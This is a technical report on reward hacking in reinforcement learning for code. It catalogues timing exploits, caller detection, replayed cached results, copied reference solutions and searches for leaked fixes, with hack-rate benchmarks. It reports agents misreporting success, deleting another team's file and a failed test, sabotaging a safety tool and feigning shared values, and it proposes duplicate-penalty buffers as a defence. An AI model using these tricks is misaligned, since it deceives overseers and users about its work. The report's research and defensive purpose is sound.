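A performance-based reward also lets a model exploit the timing measurement, and it often has no upper limit. Under the reward used by Baronio and colleagues, a kernel that only appeared to run 100 times as fast as the reference would score 100.3. If the other 15 kernels in its group were genuine and matched the reference's speed, they would score 1.3 each. The fake kernel would then have an advantage of 3.87 and each genuine kernel −0.26, so training would discourage the genuine ones. Under a pass-or-fail reward, all 16 would score the same and the group would have no effect on training.

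*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, has the most detailed counts. Its checks rejected 589 kernels submitted by agents, or 14.5% of the total. The main reasons were:

- calculating in lower numerical precision than the task required and converting the result back (6.4% of all submissions)
- replacing the functions that measure time (3.3%)
- running work where the timer did not record it (2.5%)
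- saving results during the correctness check and replaying them during the timed runs (1.6%)

The largest group of shortcuts, lowering precision, is also the least blatant, because it is a legitimate way to save time where the task allows it. Reinforcement learning can produce several of these tricks. In the initial training of *CUDA-L1* (2025), the model moved work to where the timer did not measure it and stored results for reuse. Other programs delayed the calculation until after the measurement.

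In *SWE-FFICIENCY*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) found two similar shortcuts in ordinary Python software. Their benchmark has 498 tasks from nine widely used projects. An agent receives the code and a slow workload, which it must make faster without breaking the project's tests. Its score compares its speed-up with that of the expert who originally improved the code, and the best model achieved about 0.23 times the expert's.

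Some patches made the code fast only when it detected that a timing function had called it. An ordinary user would have seen no improvement. To catch this, the benchmark's software analyses each changed file as a syntax tree, a representation of a program's structure that ignores layout and punctuation. It does the following:

1. It finds the lines that the patch added, and sets aside new files that no other changed file uses.
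2. It searches the tree for code that inspects which function called it, including under a changed name.
3. It rejects the patch if any such code is on an added line.

A plain text search would miss renamed functions and wrongly flag comments. Checking only added lines also matters, because many mature projects already contain code that inspects its callers for good reasons. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues still allow patches that adapt to the size or type of the input, since human experts often write such patches.

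The other shortcut was to store a result in the first timed run and return it in later ones. The benchmark now starts a new process for each run, so stored results are lost between runs and the shortcut no longer helps. This works without having to detect the code that uses it. The researchers don't report how often either shortcut occurred, and they observed both in an evaluation rather than in training.

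### Settling for partial credit

Partial credit helps a model that rarely writes a fully correct program, but it can also make an incomplete program good enough. In preliminary experiments, Chen and colleagues used the share of tests passed as the reward, and the models learned to keep producing partly correct programs. They replaced it with a reward in stages:

- 1.0 for passing all tests
- 0.2 for passing at least half
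- 0 for passing some, but fewer than half
- −0.1 for passing none

Smaller terms rewarded improvement over earlier attempts and a valid format.

Suppose a model has a program that passes 90% of the tests, and can either keep it or attempt a rewrite that will pass all of them or none. Under the original reward, keeping the program earns 0.9, so the rewrite is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. Under the staged reward, keeping it earns 0.2, so the rewrite is worthwhile if it succeeds more than about 27% of the time. Training reinforces whichever behaviour earns more on average, so the model doesn't need to calculate any of this.

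The finer reward from the first section, −0.3 plus 1.3 times the share of tests passed, has the same 90% threshold as the original. Stages also have a drawback, since the main term is no higher for a program that passes 95% of the tests than for one that passes 50%.

This is the mildest of the six types. The programs don't deceive anyone, and the score reflects how many tests they pass. It fits the definition of reward hacking only because the designers wanted complete solutions. Chen and colleagues don't report how often it happens, and the frequency would be hard to define because a single partly correct program looks the same as a failed attempt at a complete solution. The problem shows up only over many attempts, when the model stops improving after partial success.

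### Resubmitting something known to score

Sometimes a task includes an output that will earn a reward. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes a case in machine-learning engineering, where a model writes a program that learns from data and saves its predictions in a file. Each task includes a sample submission that shows the required format. During reinforcement learning, some models randomly shuffled the sample's contents and submitted the result.

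A shuffled sample makes poor predictions, but it is a valid file, so on a hard task it may score higher than a serious attempt that crashes. The developers noticed this shortcut because the reward on difficult tasks quickly levelled off at a very low value. The smaller models from early experiments were the most affected.

The project's main reward formula could have made this worse. It scales each task's scores to the range of the model's own results, with the best score so far at the top. If shuffled samples were the only valid submissions, the luckiest one would earn close to the full reward.

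To stop this, the developers had OpenAI's o3-mini judge every program before it ran. Flagged programs are not run and receive a reward of −0.5, while valid submissions receive between 0 and 1. This saves computing time, but a wrongly flagged program is penalized without being tested. The developers do not report the judge's error rate or how often the models resubmitted the sample.

Kernel tasks allow a similar shortcut because they come with a working reference, which the small models of Baronio and colleagues copied or wrapped. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) found the same shortcut, along with several decoys. Some programs ran a custom kernel that changed nothing, or ran one and ignored its result, and others defined a kernel and never used it. Models can also copy an example program from the prompt, which RFTHGS, a 2026 project that trained a model to write vehicle-routing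 code, had to deal with.

### Which hacked programs look alike

A penalty for repeated programs can work only if successive hacks resemble one another, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Khalifa and colleagues come closest to measuring this, in a model that concentrated on "a single stereotyped response". For most other shortcuts, we can infer the likely answer from what the program has to contain.

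How similar two shortcut programs are also depends on whether they solve the same problem. Two lookup programs for one sorting task store the same three answers, but a lookup program for another task stores different ones. Copies of a reference solution are likewise nearly identical within a task but unrelated across tasks. Similarity also depends on how much of the program the shortcut takes up. A trick that produces a false timing may take a few lines inside a long program whose other parts change every time.

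| Shortcut | What it exploits | Do successive hacked programs look alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with the check | Access to the tests or to the software that runs them | Usually. One method can work on every task, though the code around it may vary. |
| Special-casing the visible tests | Knowledge of the test inputs and answers | On the same task, if answers are hard-coded. Across tasks only the pattern recurs, and subtler overfitting varies. |
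| Finding the answer | Copies of the solution in the environment or online | On the same task, yes, because they copy the same source. Across tasks, no. |
| Deceiving a performance measurement | The way the timer works, or results kept between runs | Partly. A few tricks recur inside programs that otherwise differ. |
| Settling for partial credit | A reward for incomplete solutions | Not necessarily. They look like ordinary unfinished programs. |
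| Resubmitting something known to score | A sample, example or reference supplied with the task | Yes, more than for any other type, although decoy code can hide the resemblance. |

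## How common is the behaviour, and does it spread to other tasks?

Reward hacking is rare in some current models and routine in others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat. Its hack rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models, including these six:

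| Model | Developer | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The two highest cheating rates appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also had double-digit rates, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The developer alone is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since one Google model cheated nearly eight times as often as the other.

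### What the rates count

Gray Swan defines cheating much more broadly than passing tests dishonestly. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

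An average over scenarios can hide a high rate on one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%. TechRadar reports that Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

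There is less evidence from real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. Severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitoring each occurred in about 2% of sessions. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said the conversion was complete. These categories overlap with reward hacking but aren't the same, so the 2% figures can't confirm or contradict Gray Swan's rates.

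The earlier *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or finding the answer in nearby metadata. Reward hacking rates ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, a narrower range than Gray Swan's. Since the tasks and models both differ, the two ranges don't show whether the problem has grown.

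### Searching for answers that are not there

*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) seems to contradict the low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table. It tested eight models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline, on 20 tasks from three large software projects: Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM. The selection favoured tasks that models solve only some of the time. Agents had to plan a fix and could read the code but not edit it. The test environment blocked network access, and the real fix was not on the machine because the project's history contained no later versions.

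Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The searches often moved from the project's history to the raw storage beneath it and then to the rest of the disk. On a fault in Linux's networking code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at an earlier version and might leave the fix recoverable. It searched all three places, tried to reach the network, and finally settled on its own plan.

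Much of the difference from Gray Swan's results comes from what each study counts. Gray Swan counts runs in which an agent cheated. *Coding or Cheating?* ran each task three times per model and recorded any suspicious search, successful or not. A model that searches in 20% of its runs would therefore have at least one recorded search on about 49% of tasks. A model that searches in only 4% of its runs would have a 91% chance of searching at least once in 60 runs.

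More models tended to search on harder tasks. None of the eight searched on two of the easier ones: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label to an image format.

The studies also covered different models. *Coding or Cheating?* did not test OpenAI's GPT models because they were incompatible with its software. The only behaviour flagged in its Claude baseline across all 20 tasks was looking through installed packages while investigating a build failure, which the paper describes as ordinary engineering. Models from Z.ai and Moonshot did search, and these developers' models also scored poorly in Gray Swan's study. The two studies agree reasonably well where they overlap.

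Even among the models that searched, how often they did so varied greatly. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, the two MiniMax models each ran flagged commands on nine, while Kimi K2.7 ran them only on the build-failure task. Some flagged commands may be legitimate on other tasks as well, since a programmer fixing a missing header file could reasonably list the headers installed on the machine.

*Coding or Cheating?* attributes the searches to earlier training in environments that leaked their answers. Training strengthens shortcuts that have worked before, so this would explain why models search even where there is nothing to find. But the study involved no training, so it could not test this explanation.

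### Tests that no honest program can pass

All these rates depend on a judgement about which actions count as cheating. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini introduced in 2025, removes most of that judgement. It copies existing programming tasks and changes their tests to contradict the instructions, so no honest solution can pass.

The faulty sorting test from earlier, which requires [5, 4] to stay as it is, would work for measuring the hack rate. To pass it, a model must add a special case for [5, 4], change the test, or stop the tests from running. The hack rate is then the share of tasks passed, and an ordinary bug is very unlikely to inflate it.

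A hacking rate measured on impossible tasks shows how a model behaves when the tests and the instructions conflict, which is uncommon in sound tasks. Gabor and colleagues found that Codex hard-coded answers far more often on flawed problems than on sound ones, so the rate probably overstates everyday hacking. A low rate could mean either that the model declines to hack or that it does not know how. Semantic drift would also count as hacking, even where it is defensible.

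These problems matter less when researchers compare the same model before and after training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports such a comparison for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The researchers trained the model in coding environments it could exploit, then tested it on ImpossibleBench tasks it had not seen. Its hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on the version of the benchmark built from LiveCodeBench contest problems.

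The increase was only slight on the version of ImpossibleBench built from bugs in real software projects and on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short writing and other tasks whose prompts reveal a flawed scoring rule. For example, a prompt may ask for a thank-you note and explain that the score depends on how many phrases like "grateful" it contains. The hacking had spread to new coding problems, but much less to tasks of a different kind.

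The experiment was mainly meant to test whether character training prevents this. Character training teaches a model to follow a written set of principles, here including a rule never to game an evaluation. The researchers taught the principles through invented documents, worked examples and reinforcement learning, then trained the resulting models in the same exploitable environments. The models still learned to hack the coding tasks, even when part of the later training rewarded following the principles. On School of Reward Hacks, however, they continued to hack less than the model without character training. The rule seems to have kept some influence on the tasks that least resembled the environments where breaking it was rewarded.

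### From one exploit to another

A model could also learn one exploit and then find others by itself. The research group EleutherAI tested this in *Investigating reward hacking* with djinn, a collection of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checking program, and the problem descriptions contain hints that a model could use to work out the flaw. The group fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types and tested them on the other 13.

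After fine-tuning, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploit types when the prompt told them to look for exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25%, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. In most cases, fine-tuning made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request.

The two model families may therefore differ in how readily a tendency to hack spreads. EleutherAI had earlier tried to produce hacking in smaller Qwen 3 models through reinforcement learning, and found that they learned it very slowly unless the prompt encouraged it. Khalifa and colleagues saw hacking become dominant in one of the same models, Qwen3-8B, after it had imitated a small number of hacks. But that model did not have to discover the exploit or transfer a tendency to hack from a different exploit.

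Hacking can also spread to tasks with higher stakes. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained a model on hacks that did little damage. The model's hack rate then rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking required causing serious harm and evading oversight, though according to the report, its awareness of being in a test may have influenced the result. As with djinn, the model was trained to imitate hacks, so the result shows that the tendency can transfer but not how often reinforcement learning would produce it.

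### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

Researchers disagree most about whether hacking leads to misbehaviour unrelated to rewards. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it can. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they first told a pretrained model about some ways to game a reward. They then put it through reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and it learned to cheat, as they expected.

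They then tested the model with simple questions, scenarios in which it acted as an agent, and realistic programming work. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals, and pretended to share its developers' values. When asked to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Nobody had trained it to deceive or sabotage. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed none of this misbehaviour on the same tests.

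Anthropic's August 2026 study of Hacker Opus, the version of Claude trained on deliberately bad environments, had more reassuring results. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model behaved no worse than ordinary Opus on tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet.

However, Hacker Opus would do these things when the prompt said its work would be graded and the environment contained a clearly visible grader. It therefore misbehaved only in situations that looked graded, but almost any request could be made to look that way.

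Both studies produced a model whose conduct depended on the setting. In the 2025 study, this happened after Anthropic tried to repair the hacking model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. The model then behaved well in conversation but continued to misbehave in programming contexts. The studies still differ in that, before this training, the 2025 model misbehaved in a wider range of situations than Hacker Opus did.

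One possible reason is that the 2025 experiment began with a pretrained model, whereas Hacker Opus was a version of Claude and may already have had more training in good conduct. The choice of tests could also matter, because a model may treat a safety test that takes place in a programming environment as another graded task.

The effect may also depend on whether the model learns to associate hacking with wrongdoing. In the 2025 study, prompts that permitted hacking during training greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against hacking increased it. The proposed explanation is that permission prevents the model from learning this association. Astral Codex Ten similarly suggests that Hacker Opus may have treated gaming a grader as a way to get through training, not as evidence of bad character. An earlier experiment supports this idea. Training a model to write insecure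 code made it behave badly in general, but not if users had asked for the code for a cybersecurity class.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) complicates that explanation. It trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then taught the model to hack on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, modelled on ImpossibleBench. The documents did not prevent wider misbehaviour. Permission may work only when it appears in the prompt while the model is hacking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs deeply enough.

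Two other proposals focus on the kind of behaviour that training produces. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, whose essay is discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that quick habits such as a sensational writing style carry over to ordinary use, while elaborate plans to beat a grader do not. This suggestion rests mainly on personal experience with two models. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from graders that use looser written criteria, which it can only influence in milder ways, such as flattery. On this view, models treat people more like the second kind of grader, so their misbehaviour towards people is subtler.

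None of these explanations is established. To decide between them, researchers would have to start from one model and vary the prompt, the earlier training and the visibility of the grader separately. Current evidence indicates that training on hacks risks causing wider misbehaviour, and that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers train and test the model.

### Preferring the grader to the user

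Hacker Opus's behaviour suggests that a model can learn to aim specifically at satisfying the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this by teaching models that their grader favoured one thing and their users or developers favoured another, then checking which preference the models followed.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This is more direct evidence of a growing preference for reward than a rising hack rate would be, because the hack rate can also rise when the model gets better at finding exploits.

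A model can invalidate the test by recognising it. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted code in the style that users preferred. A model that sides with the user may therefore be serving the user, or it may be doing what it guesses the researchers hope to see.

The study also explains why such a preference could be hard to remove. If the program users want during training is also the one the grader scores highest, a model that aims to serve the users and one that aims only to satisfy the grader will write the same program. Both earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. The usual remedy is to add tasks on which the two aims lead to different programs, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those too.

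### From one agent to another

Hacking can also spread without further training when one agent reads another's code. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* trained two open models until they exploited the software that ran their tests. The researchers then gave other models up to ten of these agents' passing programs as references for new tasks. The references came from different tasks, so copying an answer would not help.

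One of the trained agents mostly added a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. After seeing ten of its programs, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its own submissions and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 76.7%. The rate was 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. A submission counted as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the vulnerable tests and failed a stricter check, so these rates exclude correct programs that contained an unnecessary exploit.

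The rate of hacking depended heavily on the form of the hack. The other trained agent mostly ended the program early and signalled success, and ten of its programs led Claude Opus 4.7 to hack in 18.6% of submissions. The researchers suggest the rates differed because a configuration file looks like a normal, reusable part of a test setup, while an abrupt exit has no obvious connection to the task.

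In a further experiment, each agent passed its successful programs to the next, and the original hacking agent took part only in the first exchange. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks along the chain. On hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce, hacking persisted in several chains. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, early exits became more common along the chain, and the code contained increasingly persuasive justifications for them.

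## What is a duplicate-penalty buffer, and how is one built?

A duplicate-penalty buffer is a store of programs that the training software checks before it assigns a reward. A new program that matches a stored one gets a reduced reward. The method suits shortcuts that look similar each time, such as the copied reference kernels and shuffled sample submissions described earlier. It changes only the reward, so GRPO still computes advantages and updates the model as usual.

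For each program the model writes, the software does the following:

1. It parses the program, which means converting the text into a form suitable for comparison, such as a syntax tree. Code that does not parse gets the reward for a syntax error.
2. It compares the program with those in the store.
3. If there is a match, it assigns a lower reward.
4. If there is no match, it runs and scores the program as usual, and may then add it to the store.

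In symbols, let s(x) be the ordinary reward for program x, p the reward for a duplicate, and Bₜ the contents of the store at step t. Then

rewardₜ(x) = p if x matches a program in Bₜ, and s(x) otherwise.

Some matching rules compare the programs' results instead of their code, so the software has to run each new program before it can look for a match.

### Origins in molecule design

The idea comes from software that designs drug-like molecules, where researchers call the buffer a memory unit or a diversity filter. In *Memory-assisted reinforcement learning for diverse molecular de novo design*, Blaschke, Engkvist and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to reward a neural network for producing molecules with desirable predicted properties. The network writes each molecule as a string of characters, much as a language model writes code. Once such a network finds one good kind of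 molecule, it tends to keep producing slight variations of it, a form of mode collapse.

Their memory unit sorts high-scoring molecules into buckets of similar ones, with room for 25 in each. A new molecule receives its full score if its bucket has room and zero if the bucket is full. The network can therefore exploit a good region until its buckets fill, and then has to look elsewhere. Low-scoring molecules bypass the memory because they receive little reward anyway.

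In one test, the network generated 30,000 molecules meant to act on a dopamine receptor. Adding the memory raised the number of different molecules with high predicted activity from 5,143 to between 21,486 and 22,784, depending on the matching rule. The number of different core structures rose from 2,635 to at least 14,850.

The activity scores came from a second model, so the network could have learned to exploit that model's errors. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the number of generated molecules that resembled known active ones outside the second model's training set also rose, from 759 to at least 3,401.

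### What to store

The smallest useful store contains only the example programs in the prompt. This is enough to penalise a model for resubmitting a reference implementation or a sample. The contents never change, so a given program always earns the same reward for a given prompt. However, the store cannot detect when the model repeats a shortcut it invented.

A buffer that holds only the current group can detect when a model writes the same program several times for one prompt. But it starts empty for every group, so it doesn't penalize a shortcut that appears once per group. Some methods reward differences within the group instead of penalizing duplicates.

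A store that lasts for the whole run can detect such a shortcut, but it makes the reward change over time. In the formula above, Bₜ grows during training, so a program that earns s(x) the first time earns p the second time. If the lookup program from the sorting task earns 1.0 when it first appears and −0.5 for each repeat, its average reward over ten appearances is −0.35, compared with 1.0 without the buffer.

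An honest sorting program that appeared ten times would have the same average. The buffer discourages whatever the model repeats, so it favours honest solutions only if they vary more than the hacks do. This was not a problem for Blaschke and colleagues, who wanted many different molecules. For most programming tasks, one correct program is enough, and penalising repeats may push the model towards contrived variations.

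The changing reward also makes training harder to monitor. The average reward can fall because the store is filling up, even if the programs are as good as before, so developers need to record the ordinary score separately.

Adding each program to the store immediately creates another problem. In a group of four, two programs might be identical and correct while the other two fail. If a correct program earns 1, while failures and duplicates earn 0, the first copy has an advantage of 1.73 and the second has −0.58, so the update both raises and lowers the probability of the same text. Waiting to add programs until the whole group is scored avoids this, but leaves duplicates within the group unpenalized.

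A large store can be slow to search. For exact matches, the software can compute a short fingerprint of each program and look it up directly, however many programs are stored. Finding similar programs usually requires comparing them in pairs. A run of 1,000 steps with 256 programs per step produces 256,000 programs, or about 33 billion pairs. The memory unit reduces this work by comparing each new molecule with only one representative from each bucket.

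### What counts as a match

Consider a short Python function that returns the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Suppose this function is in the store and the model then writes three others. The first is a copy that uses the names `numbers`, `top` and `n` instead of `xs`, `best` and `x`. The second is a copy with `<` in place of `>`, so it returns the smallest number. The third replaces the whole body with `return sorted(xs)[-1]`, which sorts the list and returns the last item.

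The similarity rule in the table measures similarity as twice the number of words and symbols that two programs share in the same order, divided by the total number in both.

| Matching rule | Renamed variables | Changed comparison | Different algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | No match | No match | No match |
| Identical syntax tree | No match | No match | No match |
| Identical syntax tree after replacing names with placeholders | Match | No match | No match |
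| At least 90% similar | No match (63%) | Match (96%) | No match (43%) |
| Identical measured performance | Match | No match | Match |

Counting programs as duplicates only when their text is identical is the weakest rule, since an extra space or comment defeats it. *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case, in which a network was trained to write programs in BF, a language with only eight one-character commands. In BF, `+` adds one to a number and `-` subtracts one, so inserting `+-` changes the text but not the result. Most characters in the network's fixed-length programs had no effect.

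A syntax tree ignores layout and comments, but it normally keeps the names of variables. To recognise a renamed copy, the software first has to replace the names with placeholders. One of Blaschke and colleagues' rules for molecules similarly reduces each core structure to a skeleton in which every atom is carbon and every bond is single. Even with placeholders, adding an unused variable or reordering two lines can change a copied program's tree.

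Matching code whose similarity is above a threshold allows for such changes, but it can also match code with small differences that matter. In the example, the function that returns the wrong answer is the closest to the original. Replacing the names first would raise the renamed copy's similarity to 100%, but the function with the changed comparison would stay at 96%, so a 90% threshold would then match both.

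Small edits can also be real improvements. In *CALM*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write heuristics, decision rules that guide a solver towards good solutions. In one case the model changed a single constant in a route-planning heuristic from 0.4 to 0.5, and performance improved by 8.29%. A similarity rule would probably have treated the better heuristic as a duplicate.

No obvious threshold avoids both errors. Blaschke and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical fingerprints. When they compared whole molecules, raising the threshold above 0.6 added little to the variety of core structures, and when they compared skeletons, that variety peaked at 0.6. These numbers depend on the chemical fingerprints and don't carry over to code.

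Another test is to treat two programs as duplicates if their measured performance is identical, regardless of their code. Both the renamed copy and the different algorithm count as duplicates under this rule, because they return the same answers as the original. The rule works best where scores are finely graded. For example, two route-planning heuristics that behave differently will seldom produce exactly the same average distance over many problems. Under a pass-or-fail reward, every correct program gets the same score, so all correct programs after the first would count as duplicates.

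Scores also have to be repeatable. Measured runtime varies slightly between runs, so two copies of the same program might never tie. Huang and colleagues penalise heuristics that use random numbers, because randomness makes evaluation noisier and more computationally demanding. The penalty also makes exact ties more informative.

A system can filter out duplicates by requiring distinct scores, even when there is no reward to reduce. *PathWise* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) uses language models to improve a small population of heuristics without training the models. The system first has the models write 30 heuristics and keeps the best six with different scores. When it later fills spare places in the population with earlier heuristics, it again requires different scores. This keeps duplicates out of the population, but a model may well write the same duplicate again because its parameters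 haven't changed.

Such a filter is useful because duplicates can stop a search. Two earlier systems, ReEvo and HSEvo, stop when every heuristic in the population has the same score. Gungordu and colleagues therefore have no results for either system on one version of the knapsack problem, where a heuristic must choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

### How large to make the penalty

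*CALM* shows how a duplicate penalty can fit into a full reward. Most of its prompts contain one or two existing heuristics and ask the model for a better one. The heuristics in the prompt serve as the store, and a new heuristic is a duplicate if it performs identically to any of them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in the first version of *CALM*, used these rewards:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
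| Missing or badly formatted answer | −1.0 to −0.9 |
| Crash or timeout | −0.85 |
| Use of random numbers | −0.75 |
| Same performance as a heuristic in the prompt | −0.6 |
| Worse than the best heuristic in the prompt | −0.375 to 0 |
| Better than the best heuristic in the prompt | 1 to 2 |

In the last two rows, the reward depends on the relative difference in performance, capped at 100%. A heuristic that is 1% worse than the best one in the prompt earns about −0.004, while a perfect copy earns −0.6. The model can therefore avoid most of the penalty by making a copy slightly worse. Only the jump to a reward of 1 for a better heuristic encourages the model to improve on the best one rather than just change it.

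How duplicates rank against failures matters because a lone success gets the same advantage no matter how small its lead over the rest of its group. *CALM* samples four responses per prompt. If three crash and the fourth copies a heuristic from the prompt, training reinforces the copying as strongly as it would a real improvement.

Ranking duplicates below crashes would solve that problem but create another. In a group with three duplicates and one crash, the crash would have the highest reward, and training would reinforce broken code. If duplicates and crashes earned the same reward, neither group would affect training, but the model would have no incentive to write working code until it produced something new.

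It is unclear how much the duplicate penalty contributes to *CALM*'s results. Huang and colleagues tried two rewards without it on two tasks, and measured the average gap between the heuristics' solutions and an optimal or near-optimal reference. The tasks were packing items into bins as they arrive and the orienteering problem, where the goal is to find the route that collects the most points within a distance limit.

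| Training | Gap on bin packing | Gap on orienteering |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.71% | 17.41% |
| 1 for an improvement, −0.375 for any other valid heuristic | 1.04% | 17.44% |
| Reward proportional to performance | 1.24% | 21.30% |
| No reinforcement learning | 1.78% | 19.89% |

The full reward did best on both tasks, but its lead over the simple improvement reward on orienteering was tiny. Both alternatives also changed how the reward treated other heuristics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

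The exact size of the penalty may matter less than its rank among the negative values. When Huang and colleagues chose those values at random but kept their order, the heuristics collected 55.17 units of reward on the largest orienteering problems, compared with 55.41 with the original values. They introduced the penalty to discourage trivial copying and did not measure reward hacking.

A penalty can also increase gradually. Blaschke and colleagues tried reducing the score as a bucket filled. If a bucket with room for 25 molecules already held ten, the next one received 60% of its normal score. This version and another with a smoother curve produced slightly less variety than the abrupt cut-off.

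### What to remove from the store

The simplest policy is to remove nothing. In the memory unit, a full bucket stays full, so molecules of that kind receive no reward for the rest of training. This prevents the network from returning to molecules it used to generate often, but it is severe for a programming task with few good solutions.

A store of limited size can discard its oldest entries instead, but the limit has to suit the rate at which programs arrive. A store of 1,000 programs that receives 256 new ones per step discards each program after about four steps. A model could then rotate between a few shortcuts and earn the full reward each time it returned to one.

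*CALM* draws the heuristics for its prompts from a pool. If the search stops finding better ones, it may reset the pool, keeping only the original heuristic and the best one so far. The chance of a reset rises by 0.05 percentage points with each round without a new best heuristic, and a reset becomes certain after 25 such rounds. The penalty applies only to heuristics in the prompt, so after a reset the model can rediscover a discarded heuristic without being penalised.

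Removing resets made the search worse, raising the gap from 0.71% to 0.98% on bin packing and from 17.41% to 19.57% on orienteering. Resetting too readily was worse than never resetting, with gaps of 1.93% and 27.22%. But these experiments changed the whole pool the model worked from, so they can't show how quickly a penalty buffer should discard old entries.

### Caches, replay buffers and programs that store results

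An evaluation cache saves each program's score so that the software doesn't have to run the program again. *PathWise* stores scores this way for later steps. Giving a repeated program its earlier score saves time but doesn't discourage repetition. One store can do both if the software skips the run and assigns a penalty when it recognises a duplicate. RFTHGS, the vehicle-routing project, also calls its store a cache, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a match affects the reward.

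A replay buffer has the opposite effect to a duplicate penalty, because it stores past successes so that the model can learn from them again. Abolafia and colleagues kept the highest-scoring programs in a ranked list, which they called a priority queue. After each update they added new programs, discarded duplicates and dropped any that no longer ranked high enough. They then trained the network to make the programs in the list more probable.

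Removing duplicates from the replay list only stops one program from filling several places, and that program is still reinforced repeatedly. A hack that earned a top score would stay in the list, and the network would keep learning to reproduce it. But replay can also make good use of a small number of honest successes. Guo and Schwaller (2024) report in *Augmented Memory* that replay drastically improved the performance of molecule-design methods, where each evaluation may be expensive.

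A duplicate-penalty buffer is part of the training software, so it is separate from any cache inside a program the model writes. Caching results is often good programming, but some of the programs described earlier saved an answer during one timed run and returned it in the next to appear fast. The buffer would penalise such a program only if it matched something already stored there.

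## What did the vehicle-routing study that used one find?

RFTHGS, the vehicle-routing project mentioned above, used a duplicate penalty to prevent reward hacking. In *Refining Hybrid Genetic Search for CVRP via Reinforcement Learning-Finetuned LLM*, Zhu, Zhang and Cao (2025) trained a language model to improve one component of an expert-designed route planner. The prompt contained working code for that component, so without the penalty the model could have earned a safe reward by returning it unchanged. They published the work under the same title at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference (Zhu, Zhang and Cao, 2026).

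The trained model's component shortened the planner's routes slightly in most tests, but the preprint includes no training run without the penalty, so it can't show whether the penalty helped.

### The planner and the component

The planner solves the capacitated vehicle routing problem, in which vehicles with a limited load leave a depot, deliver to customers and return. It must assign every customer to a vehicle and order the visits to make the total distance as short as possible without overloading any vehicle. Wouda, Lan and Kool (2024) note in *PyVRP* that a leading exact solver can prove that a plan is the best possible, but does not scale beyond a few hundred customers. For larger problems, planners search for good plans without such a proof.

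Wouda and colleagues' own planner, PyVRP, keeps a population of route plans and improves it by repeating four steps:

1. It picks two plans, called the parents.
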